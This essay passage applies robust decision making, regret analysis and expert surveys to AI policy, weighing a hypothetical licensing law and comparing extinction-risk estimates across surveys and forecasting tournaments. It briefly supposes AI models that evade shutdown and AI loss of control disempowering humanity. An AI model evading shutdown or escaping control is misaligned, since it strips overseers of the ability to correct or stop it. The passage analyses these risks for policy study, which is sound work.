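First, they listed the policies, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, and the measures of success. They used four measures, some covering only rich countries and others the world, because people disagree about what counts as success. They then used a simple computer model of the economy, population and pollution to work out how each policy would do in each future, and calculated its regret.

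One early candidate policy, No Increase, set a ten-year target of no increase in emissions per unit of GDP and kept to it whatever the cost. It did well in most of the futures the researchers first looked at. They then had the computer search for the future where it did worst. In that future, cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, while the environment could absorb far more pollution than today. Sticking to the target wrecked poor countries' economies for little benefit. No Increase scored −7 there and the best alternative scored 6, so its regret, the gap between the two scores, was 13.

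So they redesigned the policy as Safety Valve, which kept the same target but relaxed it if the cost rose above 1% of GDP. This avoided the first failure but failed in another way. In its worst future, cutting pollution was expensive and people's health was extremely sensitive to pollution, so relaxing the target led to waves of epidemics. Safety Valve scored −10 in that future, and the best alternative scored −2.

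Lempert and colleagues turned to probabilities only after this. They ran Safety Valve through 2,278 futures and found that it failed badly in 51. The best alternative in those 51 futures was a policy with fixed targets that applied whatever the cost. They calculated that each of the 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures before that alternative became the better choice. The 51 futures would then have a combined probability of a little under 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. A policymaker therefore only has to judge whether the combined probability is above about 19%.

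They also asked a panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that might make Safety Valve fail. One was a technological breakthrough that made growth much cleaner. With that possibility included, each failing future had to be only five times as likely as the others, which puts the threshold at about 12%. Safety Valve still seemed a reasonable choice to anyone who thought those futures unlikely.

The method is somewhat like the committee of probabilities that the official might use to represent her ignorance. But she would look for a policy that is acceptable under most of those probabilities, rather than a rule for deciding when they favor different policies.

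### Giving the licensing law a safety valve

The licensing law divides the official's committee, whose members put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4% and 33%. Suppose she redesigns the law so that licensing begins only if independent tests find AI models that can evade shutdown. She expects the tests to give this warning in 90% of the worlds headed for catastrophe and to give a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the warning comes, the law works as before, halving the chance of catastrophe and lowering the value of a good future from 100 to 95. Otherwise, the law has no effect.

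If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a law, the new version of the law is worth 99.5 × (1 − *p*) + 95 × 0.45*p*, since it turns 45% of the catastrophes into good futures. Having no law is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 1.2%, so all three committee members should prefer the new version to no law, but the colleague whose estimate is 0.015% still shouldn't.

This depends on the warning coming in time. If it came in time in only half of the worlds headed for catastrophe, the break-even probability would be about 2.1%, and the member at 2% would narrowly oppose the law. The member at 33% would prefer the original version, which doesn't wait for a warning.

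AI companies have used scenarios and triggers less formally. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) divided the possibilities into three groups, without giving probabilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, making it safe takes a major scientific effort but is achievable. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make it safe, so nobody should build it. Anthropic argued that research into how dangerous AI systems are would be useful in all three, since it could show which group we are in, and that in a pessimistic scenario the company's job would be to sound the alarm.

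Anthropic then used its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, to make practical decisions. The policy tied safeguards to the capabilities its models showed in tests. Like Safety Valve, this adaptive strategy didn't require anyone to decide which scenario was true. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that it also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The official's law has the same weakness, because a later legislature could repeal the trigger just before it mattered.

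Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies are the clearest example of this approach in the AI debate. They want governments to build *resilience*, meaning society's ability to cope with harm from any source. Their proposals include incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical expertise in government, and encouraging software developers to use AI to defend their systems. Most of these cost little and would help whether AI's worst effects turned out to be cyberattacks, job losses or a loss of control. But they also favor releasing open models, to avoid relying on a few companies. If AI makes it easy to engineer a pandemic, open models could do great and irreversible harm, so the case for releasing them depends on which future arrives.

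*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026, RAND) likewise argues for making resilience and risk management core parts of national AI strategy. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) thinks methods like his could repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision makers and the public.

Few people seem to have put AI policies through the full procedure. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of AI scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them, but it is only a plan. One obstacle is that the method needs a model of what each policy would do in each future. Lempert and colleagues were able to adapt an existing model of growth and pollution, but nobody has widely accepted equations that connect an AI licensing law to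 the chance of losing control.

### Emission scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists have already argued over whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions. Its experts built them with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about what drives emissions, but refused to say how likely any of them was.

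*What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued that to combat global warming we must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

The IPCC (2007) later set out the reasons on both sides. People who agreed with Schneider said that if experts didn't supply probabilities, decision makers would make up their own, without the experts' methods for controlling well-known biases. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, has to choose a single height even when given 40 scenarios. Scientists did something similar in July 2001, when a team that wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the emission scenarios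 as equally likely. The team's answer depended partly on how many high-emission scenarios the IPCC's experts had happened to write.

The other side replied that the experts' numbers might misrepresent how little anyone knew. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) accepted probabilities for physical quantities such as climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Researchers can estimate it by comparing climate models with temperature records going back to 1856. Lempert and colleagues objected to probabilities for emissions, because emissions depend on economic growth, technology and other social forces, which affect one another and may behave differently in this century than in the last. They also feared that decision makers would believe whichever probabilities suited their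 existing values, or would mistake a summary of assumptions for a fact about the world.

Schneider's side has the stronger case when someone must choose the height of a sea wall that can't be raised later. When a policy can change as evidence comes in, it is often enough to ask which probabilities would justify it. That still requires a judgment about probability, because the last step in Lempert and colleagues' method is to decide whether the futures in which a policy fails are likely enough to justify a different one. The two sides therefore disagree more about when to use probabilities than about whether to use them.

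### Choosing the futures and the options

The method also uses probabilities before its last step. Lempert and colleagues first generated 5,000 futures and threw out more than half because those futures implied implausible populations in 2050. This was probably sensible, but it gave the discarded futures a weight of zero. They also doubted Safety Valve's worst future, because it included leaders in poor countries who cared nothing about human health. They accepted that policymakers might reject it outright, but warned that perverse scenarios sometimes happen.

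Adding one future can reverse a decision based on minimax regret. Suppose the official considers a third world, in which the reporting requirement drives small developers out of business and leaves AI to one reckless company. The loss there is 50 with the requirement and 0 without it. The requirement's largest regret is now 50, compared with 38 for doing nothing, so under minimax regret she should drop it, however unlikely the third world is. If she gives that world a 0.1% chance and the dangerous one 6%, her expected loss is about 5.6 with the requirement and 6 without it, so by expected loss she should keep it. To decide whether to include the third world, she has to judge whether it is likely enough to matter.

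Lempert and colleagues concede in their 2004 essay that analysts make subjective choices about which models, ranges and policies to include, but argue that the method gives analysts better incentives. Having to produce a probability may tempt an analyst to understate the uncertainty, while having to find a policy's weaknesses gives the analyst a reason to consider more futures. A critic can also always ask which futures the analyst left out. This is an advantage, but the two can still disagree about whether an omitted future is plausible.

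Another problem with minimax regret is that its recommendation can depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a crash program to build advanced AI. It would gain 40 if AI is safe and lose 1,000 if AI is dangerous.

| Option | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | 2 | 62 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
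| No precaution | 0 | 100 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Crash program | −40 | 1,000 | 0 | 938 | 938 |

The people at 6% and 60% would both reject the crash program, and so would anyone using minimax regret. But adding it to the list makes doing nothing, rather than the precaution, the option with the smallest maximum regret, even though neither of those options has changed. In a legislature that followed minimax regret, an opponent of the precaution could defeat it by proposing a third bill that nobody wanted. Expected value doesn't have this problem, because the comparison between two options depends only on those two.

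This problem affects robust decision making less than it affects a strict minimax regret rule. Lempert and colleagues use regret mainly to find where a policy fails, and leave the final choice to people who can see that the crash program is a distraction. But Lempert and colleagues accept that whether a strategy counts as robust depends on the available alternatives.

Even a good list of futures and options won't produce agreement on policies with large downsides. If the precaution itself caused a loss of 20 instead of 2, its break-even probability would be 50%, so people at 6% would vote against it and people at 60% would vote for it. A long halt to AI development may well cause a loss that large. Both groups can support the precaution when it causes a loss of only 2, but it still leaves a loss of 60 in the dangerous world.

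## How far the answers depend on wording and on who is asked

An official who has to vote on a long halt to AI development might look up how likely other people think a catastrophe is. In surveys of researchers and the public, she will find medians from one in 30 million to more than a half, depending on who was asked and how. People with settled beliefs about the risk should give roughly the same answer however the question is worded.

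### Four questions to AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions at random, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists. They asked for the probability that:

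- future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"
- human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it
- future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years

The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% probability among the possible effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

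AI Impacts takes this as evidence that the result doesn't depend on the wording. The four medians are close, but the one for ruin through losing control of AI systems is higher than the one for ruin through AI advances of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs, and the wording probably made the difference. Perhaps "inability to control" brings a particular story to mind and makes the outcome easier to imagine.

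Rounding makes the difference look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so a median can stay at 5% while many answers change, then jump to 10% when a few more do. According to the paper, as quoted by IFLScience, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on which of the three questions they got. So a shift of at most ten people in every hundred was enough to double the median.

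The same thing probably happened between 2023 and the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. On the first question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%. Across all three questions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubled median suggests.

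Questions about dates are much more sensitive to wording. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By comparison, eight years of AI progress moved the date for tasks by only 19 years, from 2061 to 2042.

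The extinction answers vary less than that, but all the extinction questions asked for percentages, so they can't show whether a different format would change the answers.

### Percentages and odds

Karger and his colleagues tried another form of the question during their 2022 forecasting tournament. They first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they saw ten examples of known odds, including a 1 in 2 chance of tails on a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

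| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

(titotal's summary gives 1 in 30 million for extinction from any cause, which is actually the figure for AI.)

People can't have had a stable belief in a 5% chance if they give one in 15 million when asked differently. A likely explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5 already feels low. The examples may have shifted estimates just as strongly the other way, since the new median for extinction was close to the odds of a newborn becoming president. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people really believe the lower figure.

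It also changed both the form of the answer and the examples at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would need to ask some people for percentages after showing them rare events, and others for odds after showing them only common ones such as coin tosses and dice.

They would also need to test experts. Karger and his colleagues tried the second version only on the public. Experts who already have a view, and superforecasters who regularly work with probabilities, would probably change their answers less, but the change could still be large. If the second version lowered the tournament experts' 3% median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of 1,000, much less than it lowered the public's, the experts' median would be 0.003%. The experts, too, may have had anchors, because their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

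AI Impacts doubts that this is a big problem for its own surveys. If a researcher's real guess were 0.0001% and she wanted to enter a whole number, she would enter 0 or 1, so rounding can't explain a median of 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers stood for tiny probabilities too. These are good replies to the idea that people round up a tiny probability they already have in mind, but they work less well against anchoring, because a researcher who has no number in mind may take one from the scale.

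AI Impacts also points out that people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than people who hadn't. If the high estimates were a careless mistake, more thought should have lowered them. But respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little" also had a median of 5%. The "very little" group included people who couldn't remember thinking about it at all. They are unlikely to have had a settled belief, so the group's 5% may have come partly from the question.

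### What a median hides

The groups' medians are much closer together than the individual answers within each group. titotal plotted the tournament's published estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. Among 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, not counting answers of exactly zero. Their median was 0.38%, and on an ordinary chart all the answers below it bunch together. The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together. Apart from two much lower ones, they were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty.

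The experts disagreed far more about the near future, with estimates for extinction by 2030 covering about ten orders of magnitude. Most of them thought extinction by then very unlikely, but people can put very different numbers on "very unlikely". Someone who says 0.01% and someone who says one in a billion may both mean that they don't expect it, so the wider range doesn't necessarily mean the experts knew less about 2030 than about 2100. titotal calls the analysis crude and warns against treating it as rigorous.

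The gap between a survey's mean and its median comes from the other end of the scale. On the first question in the 2023 survey, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Ten imaginary researchers could produce the same figures with these answers:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 65%

The middle two answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 162%, so the mean is 16.2%, and the last two people account for most of it. If they had both said 20%, the mean would fall to 8.7% and the median would stay the same. Even huge changes at the low end hardly affect the mean. If both people at 1% switched to one in a million, it would fall only to 16.0%.

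This matters to the official, whose licensing law has a break-even probability of about 9.5%. She would vote against the law if she used the 2023 median and for it if she used the mean. The median is a typical researcher's estimate. The mean is better for calculating expected value if she thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, but a few people with very high estimates could then decide her vote. Neither figure shows how widely the researchers disagree.

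### Who answers

The 2,778 people who answered in 2023 were 15% of those AI Impacts had contacted. In the latest survey the response rate was 10%. A random tenth of researchers would represent the rest very well, but the results will be biased if people who answer have different views from people who don't. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results suspected this non-response bias, because researchers who aren't worried about AI might not have bothered to open the survey.

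Christiano worked out how much uneven response rates could matter in a discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the others, the true share would be about 20%. With an overall response rate of 15%, this would mean that about a third of the worried researchers answered, compared with 11% of the rest. The same assumption would cut the latest survey's 51% to about 26%.

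A difference that large seems unlikely. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. Even if AI safety researchers were especially keen to take part, few did, since only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, so the worried minority can't have produced it.

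Some of the bias may have made the estimates too low. Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates when they did. The latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. This doesn't rule out bias among people who never opened the invitation, but it makes a threefold difference hard to believe.

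Self-selected groups can give much higher estimates than researchers do, as Kestin and Soares found when they studied a Harvard audience. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at the university about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and answered questions and objections. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for researchers in 2023.

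People who attend an evening event about a book with that title are probably more worried than most. But Kestin and Soares had also changed the question. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise the estimates, and offered seven ranges instead of a blank to fill in. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone whose estimate was 4% had to choose the same answer as someone whose estimate was one in a million. The median fell in the middle range, 40–60%, and people with no firm view may be drawn to the middle of a list.

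Another question in the same survey allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used exactly the same wording. It asked whether people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI's progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but much of it must come from differences between the groups surveyed.

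The event also tested how stable people's estimates were over about an hour. Of the 89 people, 61% chose the same range before and after, 33% chose a higher one and 7% a lower one. Estimates changed most in the least informed group, the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their average confidence also rose more than any other group's. Eight of the ten self-described experts kept the same estimate, and the other two lowered theirs. Ten people are too few to prove much about experts, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the estimates that many newcomers gave before the talk were not very resilient.

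Interviews with AI insiders can mislead in a similar way. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published videos of 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among them, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those who agreed mostly had something to say. Their reasons may be excellent, but the official can't learn what most employees think by counting how many of these people hold a view.

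Close agreement can also come from a shared source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Language models learn from much of the same text, some of which probably discusses these very surveys, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

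### A catastrophe with a lower threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates that seem much more alarming. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies take no extra precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they put the chance at 21.5%.

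In the Delphi study, though, "catastrophe" includes anything that kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack that shut down banks for weeks could count without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues say that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, about the same as the official's for a recoverable AI disaster. The two sets of estimates could both be right, because they cover different events.

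Even within the study, experts may have had different events in mind. The definition also covered harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. When they asked experts to imagine that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. But they did not specify those efforts, so each expert may have pictured different policies.

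The published figures are means, so a minority with high estimates can raise them, as in the AI Impacts surveys. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9 to 26.4% around their 21.5%, which shows how precisely they know the panel's mean, not how much the experts disagree. Individual estimates could vary much more. When asked for their three biggest concerns, the experts spread their choices widely, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 27% of the lists.

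The experts rated only the risks they specialized in, and people may choose a specialty because it worries them. When everyone could choose from the full list, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among their concerns, although specialists had ranked it twentieth for severity. The official also cannot add up the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap, as the outcomes on Christiano's list do. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could count under two headings.

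### Comparing one survey with another

A fair comparison changes one thing at a time. The official can compare the 2023 and 2024 AI Impacts surveys because the questions were almost identical and the researchers came from the same six venues. She should look at the means and the share of people above 10% as well as the medians, and take into account that the response rate fell. She can also compare the three extinction questions within one survey, because respondents were randomly assigned to them. In the tournament, the public, the superforecasters and the experts all gave percentages for AI-caused extinction by 2100, so she can reasonably say that the superforecasters' median was the lowest. No one knows whether it would still be the lowest if everyone answered in odds.

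Most of the other comparisons that people make change several things together.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Form of the answer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | Percentage | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Percentage | 10% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | The same, if companies proceed unimpeded | Seven ranges | 40–60% |
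| College graduates, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Percentage | 2% |
| College graduates, follow-up | The same | 1 in X, after examples | 1 in 30 million |

Comparing the first two rows can show a change in opinion, and comparing the last two can show the effect of asking differently. The gap between the researchers and the Harvard audience could come from differences in the people, the assumption about companies, the ranges or the date, and nobody can say how much each contributed. The Delphi study's 21.5% doesn't belong in the table, because it is the mean estimate of the probability of a much smaller disaster.

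The researchers were asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so their answers don't give the chance that AI kills everyone, which is what people most often quote them for. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A researcher who gives 10% may also worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could write in any answer.

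The official can reasonably conclude that many AI researchers take the risk seriously and that they disagree enormously about its size. She can't check her 15% against their 10%, because hers covers the 25 years to 2051 and assumes that the licensing law fails, while their question had no date and didn't mention policy. A more useful survey would use her definition, her date and her assumption about the law. Half the experts, chosen at random, would answer in percentages and the other half in odds. If the two halves' estimates were on opposite sides of 9.5%, she would know that the form of the question could decide her vote.

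## Whether track records or debate show whose estimate to trust

Even in a well-worded survey, some experts will say 1% and others 25%, and the official has to decide whom to believe. She could trust the people who have been right before, or get the two sides to debate and see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, has tried both.

### The 2022 tournament

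From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, whose track records come mostly from questions that resolved within a couple of years. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then in teams that mixed superforecasters and experts. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts.

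The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how dangerous the world is in general.

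Some participants blamed the format for the lack of movement in estimates. One wrote, in reply to the announcement, that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and that he knew most of his teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another said he had never changed his mind in a comment thread, though he often had in conversation. Many experts also left early. One reader of the results gives the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

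Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. If the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, four months of discussion should have brought them closer. Instead, people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't expect the outcome to embarrass them. Karger and colleagues support this by pointing out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

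That pattern also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should have ordinary views about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. The lack of movement is better evidence for their account, and it counts equally against both sides.

### Predicting what other people will say

Prizes for accuracy work for a question that resolves in 2024 but not for one about extinction by 2100, because forecasters would have to wait 78 years for the money and a prize has the same problem as a bet on extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters, proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

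In reciprocal scoring, two groups work separately on the same question, and each is scored on how close its estimate comes to the other's median. If a group expects the other to be careful and well informed, its best strategy is to work out what careful and well-informed people would conclude, which is what the organizers want. The weakness is that both groups can share a mistake. For example, if everyone privately thinks the answer is 5% but expects everyone else to say 1%, each person's best strategy is to say 1%.

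The tournament tested a form of this by offering bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

This could mean that the people with low estimates have better judgment. There is some evidence that people who predict others' views well are also more accurate on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. But the test may also partly measure how typical a person's views are, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In this tournament, that assumption alone would have helped the skeptics. A participant who put AI extinction at 0.5% and assumed everyone agreed would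 have come close to the superforecasters' median, while one who did the same at 30% would have been far off for both groups.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened, and it published the results that September. The AI questions included three about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities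 each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by much more, but they overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts did worse. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

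Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules do well on those. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

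The official mostly wants to know whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about 2100, but short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible.

This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. Luck affects anyone's score over 38 questions, which makes it harder to detect a real link between skill and anything else. Other good forecasters also disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. One reader of the 2023 announcement noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had done very well in Alexander's annual forecasting contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and that he might have noticed it because he shared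 their view. Still, the official can't just trust the people with good track records, because they don't agree.

### Why the AI misses don't settle it

The superforecasters predicted AI progress less well than the worried experts did, but a rough calculation suggests this should move the official only part of the way toward the experts' estimate of extinction risk. Suppose she began by trusting the two groups equally, so that her estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was the average of 0.38% and 3%, or 1.7%. The experts gave the AI results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did (24.6/9.7). If she counts the results as one test, she should now trust the experts 2.5 times as much as the superforecasters, which raises her estimate to about 2.3%.

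She might object that there were four results and not one. Treated as independent, they favor the experts by about 65 to 1, and her estimate rises to almost 3%. But they weren't independent, since general improvements in language models lie behind all of them. And 3% is the most she can get from this argument, because it is what the experts themselves said. The law's break-even probability is 9.5%. (That figure also covers permanent disempowerment and these estimates don't, so the comparison is a little unfair to the law's supporters.)

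The calculation also generously assumes that someone who is right about mathematics benchmarks is more likely to be right about extinction. A superforecaster might have given a low estimate because killing every human is hard, or because governments would step in after the first disasters. An AI winning an Olympiad medal has no bearing on either reason, but superforecasters who gave a low estimate because they thought AI would improve slowly should revise it.

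### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and more conversation. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Karger drew on the results when he compared worried and skeptical forecasters. The institute published a summary in March 2024, and the peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Risk Analysis.

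Eleven of the 22 participants were skeptics, and nine of those were superforecasters. The 11 worried participants were all experts. The organizers found them through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

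| Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group's estimate moved toward the other's, but many participants said the project's arguments weren't the reason. At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

The organizers doubt that this was a misunderstanding, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader of the report wasn't entirely convinced, because the worried group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the skeptics' version left this out. The omission is serious because someone who thinks survival needs explaining will start from a much higher probability of extinction than someone who thinks extinction needs explaining.

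The two sides agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They were also fairly close about bad outcomes over the next thousand years (30% and 40%). But when the organizers asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics apparently expect centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly every job and AI that runs the world. Faster progress on benchmarks won't necessarily change their minds, because they already expected very capable AI.

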